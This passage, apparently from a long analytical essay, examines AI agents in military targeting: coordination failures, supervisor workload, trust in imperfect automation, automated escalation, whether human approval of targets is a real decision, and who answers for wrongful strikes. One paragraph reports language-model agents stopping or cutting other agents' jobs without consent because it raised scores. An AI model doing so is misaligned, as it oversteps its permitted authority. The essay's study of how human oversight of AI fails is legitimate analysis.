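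None of the numbers should be assumed to hold for targeting. "Safety" in the sepsis task meant treating more patients at greater expense, and it is unclear which error a similar team would favor if it had to choose between missing launchers and hitting civilians. The agents also faced no enemy trying to jam messages or plant false information, and such interference would probably make coordination worse. However, an army could give its agents far more precise instructions than these agents had.

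Both failures are easy to imagine in fire control. The fire-control agent might assign a drone before it reads that a bus has stopped beside the target, or every agent might leave the bus for another agent to deal with. An army could test for both by running a single agent and a team through the same recorded mission. It could also adopt the rule about unread messages, at least where a few seconds' delay wouldn't lose the target. But an agent can't detect a message that jamming has delayed, so the rule has to cover lost contact as well.

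### How many machines one person can supervise

A human supervisor could catch some of these failures if he had time to look. Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one person can handle. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to deal with it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

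If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 12 seconds of attention, a supervisor can attend to five others in the meantime and so supervise six in all. If each interaction takes 30 seconds, he can supervise only three. Twelve seconds may be enough to approve a new route, but probably not to examine a truck and the street around it. An army that bases its crew sizes on routine flying could therefore give him twice as many drones as he can manage once they start finding targets.

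Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) report in *Case Study* that one operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 exercise called Autonomous Warrior. They estimate that this could replace 68 or more people, since a single vehicle usually needs about four. If each interaction took 12 seconds, every vehicle would have to work unattended for a little over three minutes while the operator dealt with the other 16. If each took 30 seconds, it would be eight minutes. That seems possible when searching a stretch of sea, but much can change on a town's roads in eight minutes.

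The same software took an operator through nine steps, based on the law of war, before he could release a weapon. If each step took only five seconds, an attack would need 45 seconds of attention. With a neglect time of 60 seconds, he could supervise two drones. So 17 is a fair figure for how many vehicles one person can direct, but it is too high for the number of attacks that person can judge.

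The formula also underestimates waiting times, because it assumes that machines need help one after another. Agents that depend on one another often need help at the same time. Fog, jamming or a faulty software update could make six drones call the supervisor at once. If the supervisor spent 12 seconds on each, the last would wait a minute, during which a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover over 800 metres.

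The supervisor would need nearly two and a half hours to review all 293 flags for 30 seconds each. If an independent second agent cut the list to 94, he would need 47 minutes. A second agent that repeats the first one's mistakes would leave most of the false alarms in his queue, so measuring correlated errors matters for his workload as well as for accuracy.

### Whether one bad drone lowers trust in the rest

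A supervisor who sees one drone make a mistake has to decide whether to keep trusting the others. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice tested whether people would judge two automated aids separately or treat them as one system. They asked 36 people to watch two gauges while flying a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids could differ in reliability.

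People tended to treat several automated aids as one system, so an unreliable aid made them trust a reliable one less. Researchers call this system-wide trust. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments with four and eight gauges, in which a single faulty aid still lowered trust in the rest. With eight gauges, false alarms had a stronger effect than missed problems. The paper's own surveys found the same pattern in imagined situations. For example, people who read that an airliner's oxygen masks had dropped by mistake also trusted its autopilot and landing gear less.

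Experienced pilots may be different. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports an experiment in which 13 fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator each supervised four drones and chose one to strike a target. An unreliable drone added to their workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the others. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, said others need to repeat it.

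Much of this research treats the spread of distrust as a mistake, and in these experiments it was one, because the other machines were reliable. But drones that share software can share faults. If one labels a farm truck a launcher because the truck is on a dirt track, the others probably have the same fault, and the supervisor should trust all of them less on dirt tracks. If a cracked lens caused the error, he should distrust only that drone. To calibrate his trust, he needs to know what caused the error and which machines share the cause. A list of the drones that run the same software version would help him more than general advice to judge each machine on its record.

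A person supervising a large swarm may not be able to follow individual machines. *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* (2025) describes 20 trials in which novices used a swarm of robots as an automated cloakroom. Their trust depended mainly on how well and how reliably the swarm performed. Whether it moved in a neat grid or more organically mattered less, though it did affect how predictable the swarm seemed. This is reassuring, but results are much harder to judge in targeting than at a cloakroom, where people find out at once whether they got the right coat.

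### When opposing systems react to each other

Machines on opposite sides also depend on one another, since each responds to what the other does, and this can go wrong. In 2011, for example, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology book on Amazon above $23 million. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price just below the first's. Each rule was reasonable for a shop whose competitors were people, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent in every round.

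Two automated forces could escalate a clash by responding to each other. Suppose each replies to an attack with 1.2 times the force it has detected. After each side has replied ten times, the attacks are about 38 times as large as at the start. If each replied with 0.9 times the force, they would shrink to about an eighth. A small difference in the rules, or a tendency to overestimate incoming attacks, could therefore determine whether the clash dies out. The first attack might also be a response to a false alarm. The other side's software would then detect a real attack and respond as its designers intended.

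RAND, an American research institute, explored this danger in a wargame published in 2020. The players commanded American, Chinese and allied forces with many autonomous systems in a future crisis in Asia. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation, and that machines might be worse than people at recognising an opponent's signals of restraint. But the human players had to imagine how the machines would behave, so the game gives a plausible account of how escalation could happen without showing how likely it is.

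Newer work uses actual AI models. In Drinkall's simulated air war, the typical death toll of the civilian and dual-use strikes rose as the runs went on. Some of that rise may have come from the countries reacting to each other's attacks, but it may also have come from a long series of similar decisions. Drinkall's design can't separate the two, but an experiment in which one country always held back could.

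Language-model agents can also come into conflict over much smaller matters. Paliskara and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which agents with incompatible goals readily escalated into a "turf war". Paliskara's team also ran a computing-budget task, in which agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so developers who selected agents purely on results might unintentionally choose the more aggressive ones.

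An army can test its own agents together before using them, but it can't test them with the enemy's, so it may not learn how the two sides' systems interact until a crisis. Each new software version on either side could also change the result. A limit on the number of attacks, which the December 2025 draft in Geneva proposed for other reasons, would help. If a system has to stop after one or two attacks until a person has looked at the situation, the exchange can't go through ten rounds before anyone notices. The pause would be a small disadvantage in attacks on trucks or buildings. It would be much riskier for a ship under missile attack, but a gun that destroys only incoming missiles gives the other side's systems much less to retaliate against.

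## Does approving a target amount to deciding?

At the town, the supervisor may see only a picture of a truck, the word "launcher" and a button. By then the agents have found, ranked and assigned the targets. If he presses the button, he has approved the attack, but people disagree about whether he has decided on it. The answer matters because most rules for autonomous weapons don't apply to a system that waits for approval.

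### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that in some systems the approval settles almost nothing. She is writing about agents built on large language models that combine battlefield data and manage the fighting. She knows of no public evidence that current products such as Anduril's Lattice, a command system that links sensors and weapons, have such an agent at their core. But she expects armies to adopt them soon, partly because the Pentagon's orchestrator contest asks for orders in plain language. Her argument goes roughly like this:

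1. Two things mainly determine which target an army hits: the purpose of the mission and the information about possible targets.
2. When a language-model agent fuses the data, the agent processes both, and people don't.
3. Human judgement counts for something only if it forms part of an ordinary explanation of why the army hit this target.
4. With such an agent it doesn't, so a person's approval at the end is not the judgement that the Geneva texts and other policies call for.

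The second step rests on four features of these agents. The first is initiative. Older software asks for human input at points its makers fixed beforehand, but a language-model agent works out for itself when to ask. If it remembers that tree shade changed a vehicle's apparent colour last time, it may accept a lower confidence level or send another sensor without asking anyone. Even if engineers write a rule about when to ask, the model has to interpret it.

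The second feature is interpretation. A drone's video may show four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message about fuel implies a different number. The agent works out what the discrepancy means, and the operator can't easily see how.

The third is the splitting of goals. The agent splits an order to "maintain air superiority" over a sector into smaller tasks and reorders them when a new radar track appears. Davidovic worries that the commander's intention changes along the way. The fourth is memory. An agent may raise its estimate of a threat because a similar pattern came before an earlier ambush. It can then treat two situations differently even though they look identical to the supervisor, who can't tell whether the agent had information he lacked or made a mistake.

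### Three objections

Davidovic considers the objection that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She accepts that nobody needs to decide every step, but thinks this early judgement can be too remote from the result. Once an agent has split up the goal and revised the plan from memory, neither the developer's intention nor the commander's explains what happened. Her argument is less convincing when the commander has set narrow limits on place and time, because that choice then explains most of the outcome.

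Live oversight is a more serious objection, as she acknowledges. She replies that no person could follow so much processing in real time, so the overseer would need another AI agent, which would also have to interpret what it saw. She leaves open whether it would be enough for people to supervise that second agent. But the supervisor only has to check the few trucks that a drone is about to attack, which is a much smaller job than following all the processing.

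The last objection is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. Although she signed the papers, the officer's omission is the main explanation for the charge. A supervisor who sees only the evidence that an agent selected is in the same position as the prosecutor.

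Davidovic rejects a ban on these agents as unrealistic, because armies and companies are already adopting them, and leaves open whether an ideal world would ban them. She makes four recommendations instead:

- Governments should stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can't work, since it is then "window dressing" that distracts from better ones.
- Armies should develop new ways to test the agents, including together with the people who use them.
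- Developers should build in stronger oversight, including rules in the orchestrator that no language model interprets.
- Policymakers should limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome, depending on whether they want it for safety, responsibility, dignity or institutional stability.

The third is the most practical. At the town, ordinary code could stop any drone from leaving a boundary, however the language model interpreted the commander's order. But it is odd to argue that armies can't justify using these agents and then reject a ban because armies already use them. Existing use doesn't rule out a ban, since states banned anti-personnel mines when armies had millions of them.

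### Whether the argument proves too much

Commanders have always approved targets on evidence that other people chose. As Ekelhof pointed out, planners, lawyers and other staff shape an air strike long before anyone releases a weapon. The targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had more than 2,000 staff, and no commander could have checked all their work. The police officer in Davidovic's analogy is also human, so if the prosecutor didn't really decide, commanders weren't really deciding even before AI.

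Davidovic could reply that in those cases a person left out the alibi and investigators can ask him why, whereas an agent's omission would be traced to software. This difference matters for responsibility, because a staff officer can explain himself and face punishment. It matters less for safety, because the families in the town need the process that loses the fewest important facts, whether people or programs run it. Human staff may do better because they sometimes notice things nobody asked them to look for, but they also lose documents.

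Another difficulty is that an attack has more than one explanation. The fusion agent's ranking may explain why the drone attacked this truck rather than another. The supervisor's judgement may still explain why it attacked at all if he would have refused to approve a farm truck, but not if he approves everything. In the earlier example with 198 false alarms, the judgement of a supervisor who rejected 80 per cent of them is the main reason 158 objects survived.

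Whether approval amounts to deciding depends on whether the approver would have answered differently if the target had been different. Davidovic is right about an approver who sees only what the agent selected and can't look further, but her argument doesn't show that every approver must be in that position.

### Lavender

The best-known reports of people approving targets without exercising judgement concern an older kind of software. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published with the Hebrew site Local Call, relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said that Lavender scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, by comparing them with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Four officers said it flagged as many as 37,000 people.

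According to these officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. To confirm the identity of an alleged junior militant, officers only had to check that the target was a man. A senior officer, "B.", said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate check on expected civilian deaths followed, but two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

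Checking the target's sex could catch some mistakes, but not the marking of a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the officers said the number marked changed with the threshold. B. said that on days with too few targets, they attacked people with lower scores, who were presumably more likely to be civilians. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

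The IDF (2024), Israel's armed forces, denies most of this and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. Its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently, an intelligence officer to approve the identification, and a commander to decide on the strike after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. The army updated this statement in October 2026 and still calls the claim that its tools select targets autonomously "completely false".

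In part of the dispute, one side describes the written rules and the other describes what people did under pressure, so both could be accurate. But they contradict each other on whether the army told officers they could skip the independent examination. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

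There is some evidence beyond the six officers, though none of it confirms the 20 seconds or the 10 per cent. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a 2023 presentation in which an official of Israel's signals intelligence unit described software that uses machine learning "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes this was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology, but it couldn't document when or where the army used such tools. A reporter for the London Review of Books writes that her own sources confirmed the AI tools that +972 described.

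The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came about two weeks into the war. The claim that Israel used software to score people as suspected militants seems well supported. The review times are plausible, and B. had little to gain by describing himself as useless, but they rest on anonymous testimony that the army disputes.

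If the testimony is true, it supports Davidovic's conclusion but not her explanation of it. Lavender, as the officers described it, did not act on its own initiative or break goals into smaller ones. Senior people made the approval meaningless by deciding that nobody had to check. They also set the threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths, so human judgement explains a great deal about how many people died, but much less about which people died.

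### Twenty seconds each

The number of targets can produce the same result without any such order. If agents nominate 180 targets an hour, one person approving them all has 20 seconds for each, with no time for breaks, questions or a second look. At five seconds each, the nine legal steps in the Autonomous Warrior exercise would take 45 seconds.

The army would need six approvers working without a pause to give each case two minutes, and 30 to give each case ten. An army that buys software to save staff won't want to assign that many people, but otherwise it has to slow the nominations or accept that nobody has examined most of them.

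The number of targets doesn't seem to explain why B. spent only 20 seconds on each, though. He said he handled dozens a day, and 60 checks of that length take only 20 minutes. He may have had other work, but by his account the army had stopped asking for longer checks.

### Targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

American forces used AI to help choose targets on a large scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Officials have said so publicly. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon platform built by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system marks possible targets in satellite and drone images with a yellow box. A user can then select one of them, compare the aircraft or weapons available, order the strike and watch the result, all in one program.

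Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools did in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He added, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop, though he named no particular system. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

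CSIS puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at over 1,000, or about one every 86 seconds. After three weeks the pace was 300 to 500 a day, or one every three to five minutes, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). These rates don't prove that approval was hasty, because many people could have shared the work and staff may have reviewed the first day's targets months earlier. Estimating the time spent on each approval would require the number of approvers, which isn't public.

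In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of the 2,000-person cell from 2003. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up targeting without reducing rigour or the quality of judgement. But matching the old cell's performance doesn't show that the 20 soldiers noticed as many problems as the 2,000 people had.

The role of Anthropic's model Claude is less certain because the accounts depend on unnamed people. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the *Washington Post*'s sources, who said that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The New York Times (2026), also citing unnamed officials, wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest. Both accounts could be true if a point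 of interest becomes a target when somebody accepts it. In that case, whether approving a target amounts to deciding depends on how carefully that person examines it.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The site had once belonged to a military base, and American records still listed it as one.

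Unnamed officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, also based on anonymous sources, points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but someone had to compare them with older pictures to notice the changes. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report relayed by The Decoder, an analyst had noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database.

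Later reports attribute a larger role to the software. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three anonymous sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that officers ignored them for "expediency". EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an October Bloomberg report that cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven had recommended the school as a target, that some staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

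These accounts are compatible. People left an old record uncorrected, software passed it on, and reviewers believed it. The 2019 note resembles the missing alibi in Davidovic's analogy, except that poorly connected databases hid it, which could have happened without AI. If CNN's sources are right, the platform warned its users that the intelligence was old. The case is better evidence that haste can make an approval meaningless than that language models necessarily do.

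After the strike, Central Command reportedly tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026). That could well catch outdated records, since software can compare them with new pictures much faster than people can. It is also the arrangement Davidovic predicted, in which one program checks another and people are a step further away.

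### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

If software largely determines the target, perhaps the rules for weapons should cover that software. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that commands munitions. They argue that the current definition already depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, so it is arbitrary to apply it only to the drone when the decision is made elsewhere. An orchestrator would then need the same testing and senior review as an armed drone that picks its own targets.

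On a strict reading, their wording still leaves out the fusion agent at the town, which ranks trucks but can't attack one until the supervisor approves. They also write that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include the fusion agent, but perhaps also a program that translates intercepted calls or schedules fuel deliveries. Three senior officials can't usefully review all of those, and the dangerous ones might get less attention as a result.

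Just Security favors clarifying the existing definitions and argues that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on policy as well as capability. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out an entire mission on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision on each attack. CSIS defines autonomy by what a system can do. Its definition would therefore class the Altius as autonomous no matter how strictly an army required approval, which would give commanders less reason to keep the operator.

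But a definition based on policy treats a 20-second approval the same as a 20-minute one. A better solution might be a separate category for software that nominates or ranks targets. This software would have its own tests for missed facts and outdated records, and there would have to be evidence that the people who approve its nominations can refuse them and sometimes do. The category would cover the fusion agent without classifying it as a drone.

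### Evidence that approval is real

An army could collect most of the evidence from its own software:

- How long each approver spends on a case. The shortest times matter more than the average, which a few difficult cases can raise.
- Whether the approver can open the original video and see the date and source of every record, including those the agent set aside. At Minab, a date beside the word "military" might have been enough to raise a doubt.
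- Whether a warning blocks the attack until someone resolves it, or disappears with a click.
- How often approvers refuse, and whether they refuse the right cases, which seeded false alarms would show.
- What happens after a refusal. If superiors respond to a shortage of targets by lowering the threshold, as B. described, careful approvers will only change which people the army attacks.

The most direct test would be to replay old cases with one decisive fact changed. Testers could add a playground to the picture of a barracks, or replace launch tubes with pipes, and give approvers the same time as before. If they approve about as many attacks as the first time, their judgement wasn't determining the result. Neither Israel nor the United States appears to have published results from such a test. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab could supply some relevant details about one real attack, such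 as how long the reviewers looked at the site and what they could see.

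## Who answers for a wrongful attack?

If the machines at the town kill civilians by mistake, investigators will probably find several people who contributed to the attack, but they may not find anyone who intended the deaths, expected them or could easily have prevented them. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in a 2004 article about machines that learn.

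Suppose a bus leaves a town at dusk with a ladder and rolled carpets on its roof. The reconnaissance software calculates a 55 per cent chance that it is a launcher and a 40 per cent chance that it is a bus, but passes on only the label "launcher". A second drone, viewing it from the side, reports a bus. The fusion agent matches both reports to the same vehicle, keeps the first label and ranks the vehicle as the top target. The fire-control agent assigns an armed drone. The supervisor sees "launcher, two sightings", has 20 seconds to decide, and approves a strike that kills 23 passengers.

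### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from a case with no mistake in it. An aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should face trial when the machine does it, and argues roughly as follows:

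1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't if they warned the buyer of the weapon's limits, or if it has learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander can't if the machine really chooses its own targets, because her orders no longer determine what it does.
4. The machine can't, because holding it responsible would mean punishing it, and nobody can punish a thing that can't suffer.
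5. So nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes, and it is wrong to use it.

Sparrow bases his opening premise on respect for the dead. He thinks an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to fully control them but understand too little to deserve punishment.

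Sparrow was writing about future machines with something like beliefs and aims of their own. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 resembled artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The software at the town is much closer to those weapons than to his imagined aircraft. But he also describes a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to mark aircraft as friendly or hostile, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the computer marks one wrongly. The supervisor who approved the strike on the bus is in nearly the same position.

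### Taking a known risk

The most direct reply is that a commander, like a drunk driver, is responsible for the risks she knowingly takes. If she knows a drone is unpredictable, she has a reason not to release it near houses, and ignoring that reason makes her more to blame. Sparrow's premise about the commander seems wrong in such cases.

How much blame the commander deserves depends on what she knew. If testers told her that two in three of the software's flags would be false alarms and she still allowed only 20 seconds for each approval, she deserves a great deal of it. If they told her only that the software was "98 per cent accurate", the testers deserve much of the blame. Some deaths would still occur even if everyone took care. A weapon could pass 3,000 varied trials, operate within narrow limits and still hit a bus because of a fault nobody had reason to suspect. The commander would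 then have taken a reasonable risk, and it would be unfair to treat her as a wrongdoer. So the reply greatly narrows the responsibility gap but does not close it.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed closing the responsibility gap through what they call a "moral gambit". Designers, developers and officers would learn as much as possible about a weapon, including how unpredictable it was, and then voluntarily accept responsibility for whatever it did. The choice has to be free and informed, so an army can't impose it as part of someone's job.

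Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons that are not meant to kill. They think an officer may risk her own reputation on an unpredictable machine, but not other people's lives. Their proposal therefore doesn't cover the bus case, and they conclude that lethal autonomous weapons are unacceptable.

Extending the proposal to lethal weapons would raise other problems. An officer who wants promotion may not feel free to refuse to sign, and her signature wouldn't make the bus easier to identify. Accepting responsibility also means little if it has no consequences. In December 2021 the Pentagon said it would not punish anyone for the Kabul drone strike that killed ten civilians, although people had made every decision. Still, an officer who knows months ahead that she will have to answer for a weapon has a good reason to ask how it performs at dusk.

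### Accidents that armies already tolerate

A soldier who destroys a car because he honestly believes it is a tank has usually committed no crime. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that such accountability gaps are not new, and that autonomous weapons make matters worse only if they widen the gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody should treat the existing gap as inevitable. She suspects that armies use the word "mistake" to cover failures in the whole targeting process. She also doubts that human errors can be cleanly compared with machine errors, since people and software increasingly produce them together, as they did with the bus.

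Heller's test also depends on whether "larger" means a larger number or a larger share. Suppose soldiers wrongfully kill 100 people in a campaign, and someone is clearly at fault in 40 cases. Machines doing the same work wrongfully kill 50, with someone clearly at fault in five. The number of deaths nobody answers for falls from 60 to 45, but the share rises from 60 to 90 per cent. People living near the front would have good reason to prefer the machines. But an army that almost never has to blame anyone has less reason to improve, and the reduction in deaths disappears if it then attacks twice as often.

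Sparrow answers that accidents are regrettable exceptions, whereas it is wrong to use a weapon when there is typically nobody to hold responsible for what it does. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his conclusion depend on how often nobody could be held responsible, which he doesn't try to estimate.

### Machines in a human-led group

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that a military robot doesn't act independently in the way Sparrow's argument requires. It pursues goals that officers set, and they can stop using it or have engineers change it. He compares this with an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because he started the robbery and supervises it. On this view, the question is which of the people involved is most responsible. To answer it, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the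 robot, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands roughly how it works.

Those are good questions for an inquiry, but the bank robbery makes the answer look easier than it is. Robbing a bank is wrong in itself, so the adult is to blame for nearly anything that follows, whereas stopping rocket launchers may be lawful. Nyholm's other example, a child raking leaves for a parent, is a closer comparison. If the child hits a neighbour with the rake, the parent is to blame only if she should have foreseen it. Similarly, having someone in charge at the town doesn't show that anyone was at fault for the bus.

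Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, agrees that people remain responsible, because current machines act only within the programs people give them. He treats this as an objection to the weapons because, as the software learns, its decisions move further beyond what its operators can control or reasonably predict, but the operators still carry all the blame and any punishment.

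### Blame, crime and compensation

Part of the disagreement comes from treating moral blame, criminal liability and state responsibility as one thing. A person can deserve blame without having committed a crime, and a state can owe compensation when no individual deserves blame.

| | Moral blame | Criminal liability | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Anyone who contributed | An individual | The state whose forces attacked |
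| What it requires | They knew or should have known of the danger, and could have acted otherwise | Proof of intent or something close to it | A breach of international law by the state |
| What follows | Criticism, guilt, perhaps the end of a career | Usually prison | Compensation, an apology, or restoring what was lost |
| The bus | Probably several people, to different degrees | Probably nobody | Probably the state, if the attack was unlawful |

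Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causing an attack from being legally answerable for it. A programmer's choice may be one cause of the deaths on the bus, but a criminal court would also need to know what was in the programmer's mind.

### Why criminal law fits badly

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that war crimes generally require a person to act wilfully. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, this normally means acting with intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or knows it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". Additional Protocol I also requires wilfulness, but according to the Red Cross's commentary, wilfulness there includes recklessness, which means accepting that a result may happen. Ordinary carelessness is not enough under either treaty.

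Blame would be easy to assign in some cases. A programmer who built a weapon to massacre villagers could go to prison, and so could an officer who recklessly released a weapon in a city when it couldn't tell civilians from soldiers. The bus case is harder because nobody wanted to kill the passengers, and the supervisor thought he was approving an attack on a launcher.

In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo (2022) uses a similar case, in which a weapon programmed to attack something like a tank hits a bus full of civilians and its operator fails to stop it. Many national legal systems can punish people for failing to act when they had a duty to, but lawyers disagree about whether the Rome Statute can. Neither treaty makes it a war crime simply to neglect precautions, or defines a separate crime of attacking without distinguishing soldiers from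 civilians, which Bo thinks is the violation autonomous weapons are most likely to commit. Courts have sometimes treated such attacks as attacks directed at civilians, but that crime involves wanting to hit civilians, and the operator may only have risked hitting them.

Lowering the standard to recklessness may not help much. The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises Bo's finding that, in most cases where people and machines work together, the requirements for even lesser forms of intent might not be met. Working with the machine changes what a person notices. A supervisor who trusts the machine's label "launcher" doesn't see the risk to civilians, so he doesn't knowingly take it.

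A commander may be easier to convict if she knows how many of the flagged objects are not lawful targets. The town's software flagged 293 objects, of which 198 were not lawful targets. If she knew that figure and ordered attacks on all 293, she could be practically certain of hitting unlawful targets, even without knowing which ones they were. A prosecutor could argue that this meets the Rome Statute's test of knowledge. Unfortunately, this also gives an army that wants to protect its commanders a reason never to measure the figure.

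Command responsibility punishes superiors for crimes they failed to prevent, but Crootof shows that it fits machines badly. It applies when a subordinate commits a crime and a superior with effective control over him knows or has reason to know about it but fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Software has no intentions, so it can't commit the underlying crime, and a commander can't punish it. The human supervisor is a subordinate, but if he committed no crime either, the doctrine doesn't apply to his commander.

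The knowledge requirement is also uncertain. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander has reason to know only if she receives information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Human Rights Watch (2015) asked whether a past unlawful act by one robot would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. If a shared software fault caused the act, it is sensible to treat her as on notice about every robot that has the fault. For example, if a drone mistook a bus full of passengers for a launcher last week, its commander should expect other drones running the same version to make the same mistake.

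States could create a crime of negligently using an autonomous weapon. There is a precedent from 1921, when a German court convicted a captain of causing death through negligence after he passed on an order to kill that he wrongly believed his superior had given. Crootof opposes such a crime because she thinks convicting careless people of war crimes would weaken the authority of international criminal law. Armies can still discipline soldiers for carelessness without calling them war criminals, and the Red Cross's commentary calls for at least disciplinary action over culpable failures to take precautions. According to Bo, as of May 2025 nobody had faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system.

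### War torts

State responsibility avoids most of these problems. An army acts on behalf of its state, so the state answers for the army's violations and must make full reparation, whatever any one soldier or engineer was thinking. The state also decided to buy the weapon, chose how to test it, and has far more money than the supervisor.

Crootof builds on this with what she calls "war torts". She proposes that states pay for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons. A tort is a civil wrong, such as injuring someone with a badly maintained machine, for which the injured person can claim compensation. Tort law grew during the Industrial Revolution, when machines began injuring many people whom nobody had meant to harm. Under Crootof's proposal, states would be strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

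She gives two main reasons for strict liability. First, it may be nearly impossible to show which engineer or officer was careless. Second, strict liability gives a state a reason to send fewer drones as well as better ones, because each additional wrongful attack costs it money. If states paid only for carelessness, one that met the required standard of care would pay nothing, however many drones it sent.

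In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to settle Iran's case over the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down eight years earlier. It never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone. Crootof takes the settlement as a sign that states may be willing to pay if doing so doesn't label them as criminals.

The strict liability in the 2016 proposal may not cover the bus attack. It applies to autonomous weapons, and this system was arguably not autonomous because a supervisor approved the attack. A state could therefore avoid paying by keeping someone at the screen to press a button. It could also argue that an honest, reasonable mistake about a target doesn't violate the law of war. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), a later article with the same title, addresses both problems by extending the idea to lawful attacks that unintentionally harm civilians. The passengers'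 families would then have a claim whether or not the approval was a real decision.

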